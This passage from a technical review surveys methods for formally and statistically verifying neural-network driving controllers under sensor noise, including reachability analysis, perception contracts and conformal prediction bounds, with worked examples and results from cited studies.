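The bounds get looser at every step, and the largest losses of precision often occur where the network meets the vehicle model. Suppose a network reproduces the lane-keeping controller exactly, with readings off by up to 0.5 m and a disturbance of up to 5 cm per step. If the verification program passes on only the range of possible commands, the link between each position and its command is lost, and the computed set includes cases where a car at the left edge steers further left. At each step, the radius r of the set then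 becomes 1.2r + 0.15 instead of 0.8r + 0.15. After five steps the computed radius is 1.12 m, which exceeds the 0.85 m of room in the lane, although the true radius is only 0.50 m. After ten steps the computed radius is 3.89 m and the true one is 0.67 m.

Linear bounds avoid most of this loss because they express the command in terms of the state. α,β-CROWN can treat the network and the vehicle model as a single formula, which preserves the relationship between state and command within each step. But if the program encloses the result in a box before the next step, the wrapping effect returns.

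A real network also imitates the lane-keeping rule imperfectly. If its command differs from the rule's by at most d metres, the car can stray up to 0.75 + 5d metres from the centre line, so the network may be off by at most 2 cm. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) uses the same idea for networks that imitate a slower planning controller. It adds the imitation error to the bounded noise in the state and treats the sum as one disturbance. If the original controller tolerates that disturbance, its guarantee also holds for the network. The guarantee requires the noise to be independent from step to step, so it does not cover slow sensor drift.

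Another approach avoids accumulation by checking only a single step. Li and colleagues give a theorem for this. The user chooses a function V that measures how far the system is from its target, and the verifier checks, for all states in a region and all permitted disturbances w, that

V(next state) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(current state) + ψ(w).

Here κ is between 0 and 1, and ψ(w), which depends on the disturbance, never exceeds a number ν. If V starts below some level that is at least ν/κ, it stays below that level forever, provided the system can't jump out of the region. For the lane-keeping car, V is the distance from the centre line, κ is 0.2 and ν is 0.15 m, which gives the same limit as before, 0.75 m. The check treats sensor errors as extra inputs. Finding a suitable V is hard, and for complicated systems engineers often train a second network for it.

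### The size of system that tools can handle

Published run times show that the step-by-step method is still computationally demanding. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) splits the work between two calculations, one running forwards from the starting states and the other backwards from the goal and from the unsafe states. The system is safe if the forward sets avoid the unsafe states and the last forward set contains no state from which the system may still reach an unsafe one. For the goal, the backward calculation must instead underestimate the set, keeping only states that are certain to reach the goal.

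This way, the forward sets have fewer steps in which to grow. But each backward step needs more computation than a forward one, so FABRIC takes only a few. For the car in the table below, it took 47 steps forwards and 3 backwards. Akinwande and colleagues compared FABRIC with the best existing forward method of the same kind, on a desktop processor. The FABRIC column adds together its separate runs for the goal and for safety.

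| System | State variables | Largest network | Time simulated | Forward only | FABRIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart with a rotating arm (TORA) | 4 | 3 layers of 200 neurons | 2 s | 3.3 s | 26 s |
| Simplified car | 4 | 1 layer of 1,000 | 10 s | 2,928 s | 793 s |
| Aircraft attitude | 6 | 3 layers of 128 | 1 s | 7,223 s | 14,841 s |

FABRIC was faster on the car and slower elsewhere, although it needed 4,182 s for the aircraft's safety alone. The car result has limited generality because the test conditions were narrow. The car started inside a square 5 cm wide, if the model's units are metres, and the only disturbance changed its acceleration by at most 0.0001 m/s². The network also received the exact state. Noise in all four readings would add four unknowns at every step, so verifying a car with real sensors would probably take longer.

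Networks with smooth activation functions such as tanh need another kind of approximation. Most tools use Taylor polynomials, which match the function at one point and become less accurate farther from it. Over a wide enough input range, adding terms makes the approximation worse. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, instead used Chebyshev polynomials, which fit the whole input range at once. For the function 1/(1 + 25x²) between −1 and 1, a Taylor polynomial of degree 10 gave bounds 30 million times as wide as the function's true range, while a Chebyshev polynomial of the same degree gave bounds 1.3 times as wide.

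The improvement was much smaller in closed loops. With a tanh network controlling the cart, the largest starting set that Xie and Alanwar could certify was 1.67 times as wide as with Taylor polynomials. It was 1.05 times as wide with a tanh network for adaptive cruise control, the case closest to car-following, and there was no improvement with ReLU networks. Both methods proved the requirements for the starting sets in the published benchmarks, and their bounds agreed to eight digits.

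The cart experiments also show how looseness builds up over successive steps. With another controller and a starting set 82 times the published width, the Taylor set was at most 1.1 times as wide as the Chebyshev set for the first five steps. It was 1.7 times as wide by step 7 and 3.6 times as wide by step 9, and the Taylor proof failed at step 10. Both methods also enclose their remaining errors in boxes, and the resulting wrapping effect limits how many steps ahead either can verify. As with FABRIC, only the starting state was uncertain, and the sensor readings were exact.

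Some controllers have memory, which helps them average out random noise but makes each command depend on earlier readings. In *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, Zhang and Xu (2026) compute exact reachable sets for loops in which ReLU networks with memory represent both the controller and the vehicle. Their method needs a binary variable for every neuron that could be either on or off. If the user limits the number of these variables, the program replaces some neurons with linear bounds, chosen by the area between the bounds. The sets are exact only for the network model of the vehicle, so a guarantee for the real vehicle also needs a bound on that model's error.

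### The least noise that causes a crash

An engineer who has a controller but no sensor yet may want to know the smallest sensor error that could cause a crash. Researchers have built an exact search for this error that works on controllers that choose from a short list of actions, such as "turn left" or "go straight".

The search builds a tree in which each node is a state and each branch is an action. For each branch, a network verifier finds the smallest sensor error that would make the controller choose that action. This error is zero for the action the controller would choose anyway. The search always continues with the branch that needs the least error, and it stops when it reaches an unsafe state.

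The noise bound a path requires is its largest single error, not the sum of its errors. Suppose a car crashes if its controller wrongly holds its speed three times in a row, and this takes sensor errors of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.5 m. The path then needs a noise bound of 0.6 m. If every other path to a crash needs more, the controller is safe from that starting state with any sensor whose error stays below 0.6 m. If the program runs out of time, the controller is still guaranteed to be safe for errors below the noise level the program has reached, for runs up to the chosen length.

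The researchers applied the search to four systems: a cart that balances a pole, a simulated lunar lander, an aircraft joining a formation, and ACAS Xu. They concluded that noise below 1% of a sensor's range could make such systems fail, but the results varied between systems. For ACAS Xu, the least noise that caused a failure, in this case a collision, was 0.63% of each input's range. The least was 1.6% in one set of tests on the cart and 7.1% in the formation task, where it corresponded to less than 100 feet (30 m) in the sensed positions. The ACAS Xu figure is compatible with the collisions Bak and Tran found under perfect sensing, because the researchers excluded encounters that ended in a collision without noise.

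An error given as a percentage of an input's range can also seem smaller than it is. When only the measured direction to the other aircraft was noisy, a collision required an error of at least 4.96°, or 1.4% of the full circle. An error of that size would shift the sensed position of a car 100 m away by 8.7 m, far more than the errors of the car radars discussed earlier would.

In these experiments, a single bad reading was never enough to make a run unsafe. Most of the unsafe ACAS Xu and formation runs needed errors in more than three quarters of their steps. Independent random errors would rarely produce that pattern, but a constant offset or slow drift in the wrong direction might.

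The guarantee is exact for one starting state, apart from a tolerance of 0.01% of the sensor range. To compare many starting states, the researchers used a statistical search, which needed about 110 runs to get close to the lowest value for ACAS Xu and often settled on 0.65% instead of 0.63%. The main limit is the size of the tree of possible action sequences. The controller in the formation task had 16 possible actions, so ten steps allow about a trillion paths. Steering and braking commands on a road car usually vary continuously. When the researchers replayed the harmful noise on a continuous version of the formation controller, the aircraft came close but never collided.

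### A parking controller in simulation

In 2024, Bellotti, Berta and colleagues tested a controller that had learned to park by trial and error in the driving simulator CARLA (*Robustness Verification of a Reinforcement Learning-based Agent for Automated Car Parking*). Five times a second, the controller received 61 lidar distances and a few vehicle signals, along with the previous four sets of these readings. It parked successfully in 96% of attempts.

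They took three tight situations from successful runs and defined two dangerous commands for each, such as strong acceleration towards a parked car. Using Marabou, they confirmed that the network gave none of the six commands when the readings were exact. This result is weak because each check covered only one set of readings, so running the network on those readings would have given the same answer.

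Bellotti and colleagues then added noise to the lidar readings, with 1,000 random samples at each level. In one situation, up to 11% of samples under Gaussian noise produced the dangerous command. In most cases, the rate of dangerous commands rose with the noise and then fell, because the controller increasingly left the car standing still. In the first situation, the rate peaked at a standard deviation of 0.6, which is 30% of the full range of readings (−1 to 1) and much more than a working lidar would produce.

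Standing still is a good response in a car park, where the driver can take over, but it can be dangerous in a motorway lane. Nobody had trained the controller to stop when its readings were noisy, so there is no reason to rely on it stopping in other situations. Because Bellotti and colleagues drew the noise at random, their results are failure rates for that noise. A guarantee would require using Marabou to check whole ranges of readings, which they leave to future work.

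### Training for robustness

Engineers can train a network in ways that make it easier to verify. In *adversarial training*, a program searches for inputs that break the requirement and adds them to the training data. In *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026) train a controller together with a function that certifies it, then check both with α,β-CROWN. The region in which they could guarantee robust performance had up to 78 times the volume of the region they obtained with a method based on matrix inequalities, which they derived for comparison. With four state variables, a region 78 times larger would be about three times as wide in each direction. The guarantee covers disturbances and uncertainty in the model, but it would have to be extended to cover errors in sensor readings.

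Adversarial training fixes only the failures that the search finds. *Certified training* adjusts the network until the worst-case bound computed by the verifier meets the requirement. According to Li and colleagues, this made a controller for a simulated two-dimensional quadrotor five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples.

*Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) builds in a limit on how steeply its networks can respond. The disturbance bound can depend on the state, which would suit sensor errors that grow with distance. One of the two networks measures progress towards the target, like the function V above. The limit doesn't make this network less effective, because multiplying V by a constant doesn't affect the proof.

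Limiting how sharply a network responds to its inputs reduces the effect of sensor errors, but it also weakens the response to real changes. If a network can change its braking by at most 0.5 m/s² for every metre of sensed gap, a 1 m error changes the braking by at most 0.5 m/s². But if only the gap changes, it must shrink by at least 16 m for the car to go from no braking to 8 m/s². With a limit of 2 m/s² per metre, 4 m can be enough, but the same 1 m error can change the braking by 2 m/s². Preparing for the worst case can also make ordinary driving less smooth, just as raising the lane-keeping car's gain from 0.1 to 0.5 reduced its largest possible deviation but made it wander more under random noise.

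How robust a network appears also depends on the method used to measure it. A proof gives a lower limit on the input error the network tolerates, and a successful attack gives an upper limit. Xie and Alanwar calculated the exact tolerance for a simple choice between three options as 0.750. Interval arithmetic could certify only 0.456, linear bounds between 0.576 and 0.614, and their best polynomial 0.654. The gap can be much wider for deep networks. A network with six hidden layers that they trained to sort points in a plane into three classes was right for 99.2% of new points, but with input errors of up to 0.18, their method could not certify 52% of the plane. Some of that area lies so close to a boundary between classes that the answer can change, but much of it may be safe.

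Attacks err in the opposite direction. For the cart with the pole, the exact search found that noise of 1.6% could cause a failure. An attack that used a trained network first succeeded at 1.65%, but two simpler attacks needed 13.2% and 14.7%. An engineer who had tried only the simpler attacks would have overestimated the tolerable noise by a factor of eight or nine.

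## Controllers that steer from camera or lidar data

Some driving networks map a camera image directly to a steering command. Unlike the controllers in the previous section, they produce no position estimate that an error bound ε could apply to. Other systems use one network to estimate the car's position from an image or lidar scan, and a separate controller to act on the estimate. In either case, a proof about the closed loop must cover everything the sensor could record in each state of the car.

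### Which images are possible

No simple formula describes the images a road scene can produce. A 640-by-480-pixel colour image contains 921,600 numbers, which depend on the lighting, the weather and the surfaces of everything in view as well as the car's position.

Many robustness checks avoid this problem by letting every pixel change independently by up to a fixed amount. Suppose asphalt has a brightness of 0.4, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and lane markings have a brightness of 0.7. If every pixel may change by 0.15, the permitted images include one with no visible markings, and at 0.3 they include one with the markings in the wrong place. Nightfall could easily darken the asphalt to 0.1, so a bound wide enough to include night also includes both of those images. A controller could not steer correctly from either image, but a camera on that road would never produce them.

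For simple artificial scenes, a program can calculate the camera images exactly. In *Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems*, Habeeb, Deka and colleagues build scenes from coloured triangles and calculate which pixel each corner falls on. A camera can move slightly without changing any pixel, so they divide a drone's possible positions into regions within which the image, and therefore the controller's command, stays the same. Their basic method worked in scenes with around 100 triangles, for a drone whose camera always points the same way.

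*Abstract Rendering* (2025) handles much richer scenes, made of up to 750,000 Gaussians, which are small blurred blobs of colour. It computes bounds on the image that hold for every camera position in a continuous range. Such methods work best for changes of viewpoint, while fog and darkness have to be modelled differently.

### Blends of clear and degraded images

Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, describe degraded visibility with a single number. In the simulator CARLA, they placed the camera at a point on the road and rendered the view twice, once in clear conditions and once in fog, at night or in low sun. They then considered every blend of the two:

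image(s) = clear image + s × (degraded image − clear image),

where the strength s lies between 0 and 1. The lane markings stay in place, and the set has one unknown instead of thousands. Bound propagation then gives limits on the steering command for all strengths. To tighten those limits, Ghalan and colleagues split the range of strengths into 16 pieces at each point on the road.

They had first tried a standard formula for fog. Its images looked fairly similar to the simulator's foggy images, but the network reacted far more strongly to them. They also rejected real photographs, because the clear and foggy pictures came from separate drives and so differed in viewpoint as well as fog. Rain didn't work because the simulator draws it with random changes over time.

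Ghalan and colleagues used two simulated roads, a highway and an urban arterial road with tighter bends. For each road, they trained one small network on clear images only and another on all four conditions. These small networks had between 5,152 and 101,888 neurons, and each learned from a larger, unverified network. The small networks steered a simulated Tesla Model 3 at a constant 8.9 m/s (32 km/h), issuing five commands a second.

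The lane is 3.5 m wide and the car 2.164 m, so the car's centre may stray (3.5 − 2.164)/2 = 0.668 m from the centre of the lane. To convert this distance into a steering tolerance, suppose the steering angle is wrong by a constant amount Δ. The car's heading error then grows steadily, and its sideways error grows with the square of the time:

sideways error = v²T²Δ / 2L.

Here v is the speed, L is the distance between the axles (3.005 m), and T is how long the error lasts before the car corrects it or leaves its lane. Ghalan and colleagues chose T = 1.85 s from the steering error at which cars on the highway began to leave their lane, and they used the same value for the arterial road. With this value, a steering error of 0.84° uses up the whole 0.668 m. That error is 0.0120 of the network's maximum steering angle of 70°.

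An error in a single image hardly moves the car, so they apply this tolerance to the average shift in steering over the whole route. On the arterial road they took 133 points, one for every 1.6 s of driving, and calculated how far the degraded image at each point can shift the steering from the network's command for the clear image. They call a network certified if the average of these shifts stays within the tolerance for every combination of strengths, including combinations in which the fog thickens and thins from one point to the next.

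Ten strengths at each of 133 points would make 10¹³³ combinations, too many to test by driving, but the calculation takes only minutes because the strengths at different points don't interact. The program can search each point separately for the largest shift, then average those shifts to get the largest possible average.

The table gives the car's largest distance from the centre of the lane in the test drives, followed by the verdict.

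| Network | Clear | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, trained on clear images | 0.28 m, certified | 0.40 m, certified | Left lane, not certified | Left lane, not certified |
| Highway, trained on all four conditions | 0.12 m, certified | 0.11 m, certified | 0.26 m, certified | 0.16 m, certified |
| Arterial, trained on clear images | 0.42 m, certified | Left lane, not certified | Left lane, not certified | Left lane, not certified |
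| Arterial, trained on all four conditions | 0.40 m, certified | 0.59 m, not certified | 0.30 m, not certified | 0.67 m, certified |

The four verdicts for clear conditions are uninformative because they come from comparing each clear image with itself. Ten of the other twelve verdicts agree with the driving results.

The two exceptions are fog and night for the arterial network trained on all four conditions, which drove safely in both but was not certified for either. No single strength of either condition, applied to the whole lap, pushes the average shift outside the tolerance. Ghalan and colleagues found strengths that vary along the road and push the average to 1.18 times the tolerance in fog and 1.21 times at night, so loose bounds did not cause the failures to certify. But to reach those values, the visibility would have to change every 14 m in the most harmful way.

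More surprisingly, the arterial network trained on clear images exceeds the steering tolerance at partial strengths of fog and low sun but not at full strength. Fog shifts its steering by an average of 0.69 times the tolerance at full strength and 1.01 times at a strength of 0.41. Low sun shifts it by 0.37 times the tolerance at full strength and 1.87 times at a strength of 0.60. A check of only the clear and fully degraded images would have certified both cases.

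### Why a certificate doesn't prove that the car stays in its lane

Averaging over the route lets errors cancel. If the steering were off by twice the tolerance to the left for half the lap and to the right for the other half, the average error would be zero, but by the formula above the car would leave its lane after 1.3 s. Ghalan and colleagues had tried using only the worst image instead, but that test rejected networks that drive well. Averaging over each stretch of about 1.85 s would fit their formula better but would need more closely spaced points.

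Their results suggest that this is a real weakness. The test drives used full-strength fog and low sun, and the arterial network trained on clear images left its lane in both, although its average shifts at full strength were well within the tolerance. The highway network trained on clear images also left its lane in low sun, where the search found no single strength that took the average outside the tolerance. So in three of the five cases where the car left its lane, the average error under the conditions it drove in was within the tolerance. The method withheld certificates in these cases because of other strengths, or strengths that varied along the road. Ghalan and colleagues attribute the two arterial failures to the intermediate strengths, but nobody has yet driven the car at those strengths.

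The calculation also covers only the views from recorded camera positions, which no longer match what the camera sees once fog causes the car to drift half a metre to one side. It measures only the shift from the clear-image command, which may itself be slightly wrong. In low sun, the certified arterial network used nearly all of its 0.668 m allowance.

The verdicts also depend on the fitted reaction time, T. Every highway verdict stays the same when T varies by a factor of 1.7, but the fog result on the arterial road is much more sensitive. If T were 1.83 s instead of 1.85 s, the shift at strength 0.41 would have been within the tolerance.

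Finally, the certificate covers blends of the clear and foggy images, but fog of intermediate density may produce images outside that set. If thick fog lets through 36% of the light from an object 50 m away, fog of half the density would let through 60%, while an equal blend of the two images corresponds to 68%.

The method is therefore better suited to finding conditions that merit a driving test than to replacing driving tests. It has to be repeated from scratch for each trained network. When Ghalan and colleagues trained 16 more arterial networks on all four conditions, none passed a stricter driving test, and every network that reached the fog test failed it.

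### Networks that stand in for the camera

A proof about the closed loop needs images for every position the car could reach, including positions where nobody recorded any. One solution is to replace the camera with a *generative model*, a network that produces an image from a description such as the distance to an obstacle. The whole loop then consists of networks and equations, so a verifier can compute its reachable sets.

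Earlier studies used generative adversarial networks (GANs), which learn to generate images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. A GAN also takes random numbers as inputs to vary the images. These numbers have no physical meaning, so nobody knows which range corresponds to real conditions. If the verifier covers a wide range, it has to check many images that the camera would never take.

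In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) leave out the random inputs, so their model produces exactly one image for each state. They train it to be most accurate in the parts of the image that affect the controller's command. In four simulated tasks, including emergency braking, the computed limits on the robustness value were 1.9 to 69 times narrower than with a GAN.

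A single image per state can't represent changes in lighting. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) give their model a few extra inputs that stand for physical quantities such as lighting, so a proof covers a stated range of conditions. The verifier lets these inputs change at every step, so the proof must also hold for light that flickers 20 times a second, which makes the analysis stricter than necessary.

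Akinwande and colleagues tested the approach on a simulated car that has to stop before a stationary obstacle. One network estimates the distance from a 32-by-32-pixel image, and another controls how hard the car brakes. They divided the possible starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells.

| Stand-in for the camera | Verification method | Proved safe | Failing run found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
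| Greyscale GAN | Earlier method | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
| Greyscale GAN | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| Colour model with physical inputs | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

The complete greyscale result shows that the verification method works, but it still relies on a GAN. The colour result uses the new model, but after 550 hours on a graphics processor, 1,825 cells were still undecided, and the program hadn't yet analysed 1,822 of them. To make the colour system easier to verify, Akinwande and colleagues also replaced its original distance network, which had an average error of 0.17 m, with a simpler one that had an average error of 0.38 m.

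All these proofs apply to the model that stands in for the camera. On images it hadn't seen in training, the colour model scored 0.82 for structural similarity to the simulator's images, where 1 means identical, and a GAN with 130 times as many parameters scored 0.49. That is a large improvement, but an average similarity score doesn't limit how wrong the braking command could be. If the model never generates the kind of glare that makes the network misjudge the distance, the proof doesn't cover it. Akinwande and colleagues trained their model only on simulated images, and they acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects it to a camera.

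Results from simulated images also don't always hold in the real world. Habeeb and colleagues cite an experiment in which 93.3% of the runs that were safe in simulation were also safe on a real track, and 62.5% of the runs that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe on the track. These figures support using simulation as a guide, but about one in 15 runs that were safe in simulation was unsafe on the track.

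Generative models can also help check a controller's response to a single image. In *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, Parameshwaran and Wang (2025) use one to check that a network gives suitable commands for whole groups of similar images, such as views of a left turn. They don't analyse how the car moves afterwards.

### Contracts for perception

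When a system estimates positions before it acts, a proof can leave out the images altogether. A *perception contract* states, for each true state of the car, which estimates the perception software may return. It must meet two conditions:

- *Conformance*: the software's real estimates always lie within the permitted set, in the stated range of environments.
- *Correctness*: the car stays in a safe region if the controller acts on any permitted estimate.

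The lane-keeping car with a gain of 0.2 illustrates such a contract. The car has 0.85 m of room on each side and a disturbance of up to 5 cm per step. It will stay within that room in the next step if the error in its sensed position is at most 4 − 4|x| metres, where x is its offset from the centre line in metres. The contract can allow an error of 4 m when the car is in the centre but only 0.6 m when it is at the edge of that room, whereas a fixed bound would have to be 0.6 m everywhere.

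Researchers can prove correctness with the methods of the earlier sections, but they can only test conformance, because conformance concerns real images. Perception contracts were applied early on to lane keeping on a straight road. In *Refining Perception Contracts*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) later constructed contracts from data for an aircraft landing on a runway and a drone flying through gates. Their method also identifies conditions that might make the system unsafe, such as a low sun.

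Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, use a contract in reverse while the car drives. Their program takes each estimate and computes a set of true states that could have produced it. The controller then acts on the riskiest of these states, for example the one that puts the car closest to the vehicle ahead. They prove that this keeps the car safe if the set always contains the true state. In practice, they compute the set with a network trained on about 5,000 pairs of true and estimated states.

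They tested the correction in CARLA on a car that followed another vehicle and kept to its lane, using cameras and two standard vision networks. Three controllers, three road shapes and six kinds of weather made 54 scenarios. The car completed all of them safely with perfect perception, but with the vision networks it failed in 45, which were all the bad-weather scenarios. The correction made 33 of those 45 safe, and the drives took 2.8% longer on average.

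Miao and colleagues traced the other 12 failures to moments when the true state lay outside the computed set. In separate test data, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time, but the theorem requires it to do so every time. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that the 33 successes in simulation would be repeated.

### Designing perception and control together

A controller can also choose a path on which its perception is more accurate. *VISION-SLS* (Leeman, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision network to reduce each image to a few numbers that are approximately a linear function of the car's state. It then uses sample images to fit a bound on the remaining error that varies with position. It optimises the path and the feedback controller together, calculating how far sensor errors and disturbances could push the car from the path and keeping that whole region clear of obstacles.

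In a simulated car park with an overhead camera, an obstruction hid part of the area. The joint design planned a path around the hidden part, where the error bound was large, while a simpler design that assumed perfect perception planned a path through it. The car broke a constraint, such as by hitting an obstacle, in 1.6% of 750 runs with the joint design and in 6.5% with the simpler one. A strict guarantee would allow no violations, so at least one of the assumptions must have failed in the joint design's runs that had them. The fitted error bound is a likely cause, since it covered only 99% of the tested states.

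Leeman and colleagues also report 100% safety on a one-tenth-scale racing car, compared with 93% for an earlier method. This test used 64 lidar distances and no camera images, so it doesn't show that the method is better at driving from images. The researchers took the 93% from the earlier method's published results, and trained their own perception on data from that method's code.

A real robot steering through an office by its onboard camera stayed inside the computed tubes in all three runs. Three runs are weak evidence of reliability, because a robot that failed one run in ten would still complete three in a row 73% of the time.

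### A learned noise model for lidar

Lidar scans are easier to calculate than images, because the distance along each ray follows from the shape of the surroundings. Researchers used such a calculation to verify neural controllers for a one-tenth-scale racing car in a corridor, but the real car then crashed several times. Shiny surfaces reflected some rays away, so the scans showed gaps in solid walls. When the researchers covered those surfaces, the car crashed much less often.

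Waite, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems*, added this effect to the calculation. A network predicts from the car's position and the calculated scan which of the 21 rays would disappear, and the model sets those rays' distances to the lidar's maximum range. They trained the network on 115 recorded drives of the real car. Another network repairs the distorted scans before they reach the controller.

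With both networks in the loop, they proved that the car gets around a right-hand bend safely from any starting position within a 20 cm range. The car's starting heading and distance from the bend had to be exact. The proof divided the range into 8,236 intervals, on average 0.024 mm wide. Each took about three hours to verify, for a total of 2.8 years of computing, although many ran in parallel. One reason it took so much computing is that a ray may disappear at some positions in a set but not at others. The verifier then has to follow each possibility separately, and it followed an average of 6.9 branches per interval.

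The evidence for the noise model is mixed. The version used in the proof predicted every ray correctly in 87% of the recorded scans, but Waite and colleagues used all 115 drives for training, leaving none for a separate test. The modelled and real scans led to similar steering commands on average, but at some moments the commands differed by the full steering range of 30°.

They also compared simulated and real drives without the network that repairs the scans. With the controller in the proof, 92% of simulated drives and 90% of real ones were safe. With another controller, 29% of simulated drives were safe but every real one ended in a crash, so the model overestimated that controller's safety. They left tests of the verified system on a real car to future work.

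Two years later, *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* dropped the model of individual rays. A network estimates the racing car's state from the lidar scan, and recorded drives provide a separate bound on its error for each region of the track and range of headings. The verifier adds these bounds to the reachable set. It also merges overlapping branches instead of following each to the end, which makes the set a little larger but keeps the number of branches manageable. The resulting sets were much smaller than with error bounds that vary only with time. The guarantee holds with a chosen probability, provided that new drives come from the same mix of starting positions and sensor conditions as the recorded ones, so engineers have to record new drives if the corridor changes, for example if someone adds a shiny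 door.

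## Guarantees and failures found by sampling

The racing-car guarantee at the end of the last section holds only with a chosen probability, because part of it comes from recorded drives. Engineers can also rely on test runs alone. They then need a simulator or test track and enough runs, but no equations for the car or its sensors.

### What random runs can show

Suppose a simulated car completes n independent runs without a failure. If each run fails with probability p, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance drops to 5% when p is about 3/n, so an engineer can conclude with 95% confidence that p is below 3/n.

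Ten thousand runs without a failure put the failure probability below 0.03%. If each run covers a minute of driving, that bound still allows a failure every 56 hours. To show that failures happen less than once per million hours, the car would have to drive three million hours without a failure. Estimating a small probability takes more runs than bounding it. For a standard error of 10% of the estimate, an engineer needs about 100 failures, which means 100 million runs if one run in a million fails.

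The result also applies only to the kind of noise in the runs. One example is the car-following controller that sets the acceleration and tends to oscillate. If the error in its estimated gap takes a new, independent value between −1 and +1 m every tenth of a second, the gap varies with a standard deviation of about 9 cm. The worst sequence of errors within the same bound makes the gap 3 m too short. Millions of random runs would almost certainly never come near that. They would be good evidence that the car copes with independent errors, but no evidence of how it handles a slow drift.

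### Error bounds from recorded data

*Conformal prediction* turns recorded errors into an error bound with a stated *coverage*, the probability that a new error stays within the bound. It works with any detector and any distribution of errors. An engineer measures the detector's error in each of n recordings that were not used to train it. For a target coverage of 1 − α, the bound is the k-th smallest error, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

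With 99 errors and a target of 90%, the bound is the 90th smallest error. A new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so the probability that it exceeds the bound is at most 10%. This argument requires the errors to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of the old and new errors is equally likely.

High coverage still takes a lot of data. A 99.7% bound needs at least 333 errors, because with fewer than that k exceeds n and the bound is not finite. A bound that only one error in a million may exceed needs at least 999,999.

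The guaranteed coverage is also an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have collected. With 99 errors, the true coverage of a single bound typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) compares the ordinary method with corrected versions, which guarantee with 90% probability that the bound from the collected data has at least 90% coverage. Two of the corrections need at least 135 errors to do this, while the ordinary method can give a bound with 90% average coverage from nine.

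Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction*, applied the method to camera detections in three driving datasets. They computed a 90% bound for each of the four numbers that define a box in an image. The four failure probabilities could add up to 40%, so the guarantee for a whole box is 60%. The measured coverage was between 69% and 75%. A 95% guarantee for the whole box would require a 98.75% bound for each number.

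A single bound for all objects is wider than necessary for the easy ones, so Ries and colleagues also scaled the bounds by the detector's own estimate of its uncertainty. On one dataset, this raised the average overlap between the enlarged box and the true one from 75% to 80%. Coverage fell from 75% to 72%, still above the guaranteed level.

Their bounds are in pixels, and a few pixels can correspond to many metres. Suppose a car 1.5 m tall and 50 m away appears 30 pixels high. If the measured height may be off by 3 pixels, software could infer any distance from 45 to 56 m. A bound on a detected box also gives no protection against a car the detector missed, because there is no box to enlarge.

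*Formation-Aware Adaptive Conformalized Perception for Safe Leader-Follower Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) applies conformal prediction to robots that follow a leader by camera. The method computes a separate error bound for each region of relative positions and passes the bounds to a control barrier filter. Separate bounds suit errors that grow with distance, but each region needs enough recordings of its own.

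### From single frames to whole trips

A sensor that delivers ten frames a second produces 36,000 frames an hour, so if a bound holds for 99.7% of them, errors exceed it about 108 times an hour. The taxiing aircraft was safe for bounds that covered 99.68% of the observed errors, but at that frame rate errors would exceed those bounds about 115 times an hour.

The causes of large errors last longer than one frame (0.1 s). A lorry that hides part of a car in one frame usually still hides it in the next, rain continues, and a tracker carries earlier errors forward. The 108 bad frames might therefore form a single stretch of 10.8 s. If the errors were independent, the bad frames would mostly be isolated, and only 16% of one-minute trips would have none.

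A gap reading that is 3 m too long in one frame causes the controller that sets the car's speed to shorten the true gap by 15 cm. If the reading stays 3 m too long for 10.8 s, the true gap shrinks by almost 3 m.

Coverage per frame therefore doesn't determine coverage per trip. The bound fails on every trip if each trip contains a bad frame, but it holds on 99.7% of trips if the bad frames fill a few trips completely and occur on no others.

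Calibration data are also less informative than they look, because frames from the same drive are dependent. Ten thousand frames from ten drives cover only ten drives, and if none of those was in fog, the data include no examples of fog, however many frames there are.

One way to cover a whole run is to divide the permitted failure probability among its steps. For 95% coverage over 50 steps, each step needs 99.9% coverage, which requires at least 999 recorded runs. An hour-long run at ten frames a second would require about 720,000 recorded hours. This method is valid however errors at different steps depend on each other, but the bounds become very wide.

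*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* lessens this problem by dividing the failure probability among a few regions of the track instead. For the small racing car, the bounds held throughout 97.5% of 2,000 test runs, against a target of 95%. With these bounds, the verifier could prove that the car stays at least 21.0 cm from the walls, compared with 19.8 cm for the best bounds that vary with time. The total area of the reachable sets shrank by only 0.5%, compared with 21% in a simpler simulated task. Each racing run lasted five seconds, so a 5% failure rate would still allow the bounds to fail in one run per 100 seconds of driving.

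Another way is to treat each trip as one sample and record only its largest error. Nineteen trips are then enough for a 95% bound on the error over a whole trip, although that bound is the largest error recorded on any of the 19.

*Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection* (Chang and Ahmed, 2026) uses this idea to bound the clearance between a planned path and other road users over the next four seconds. For each recorded driving session, Chang and Ahmed calculate how far the planner overestimated the clearance. They then subtract a conformal bound on this overestimate from every new prediction. They used 150 sessions from Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore for calibration and another 150 for testing.

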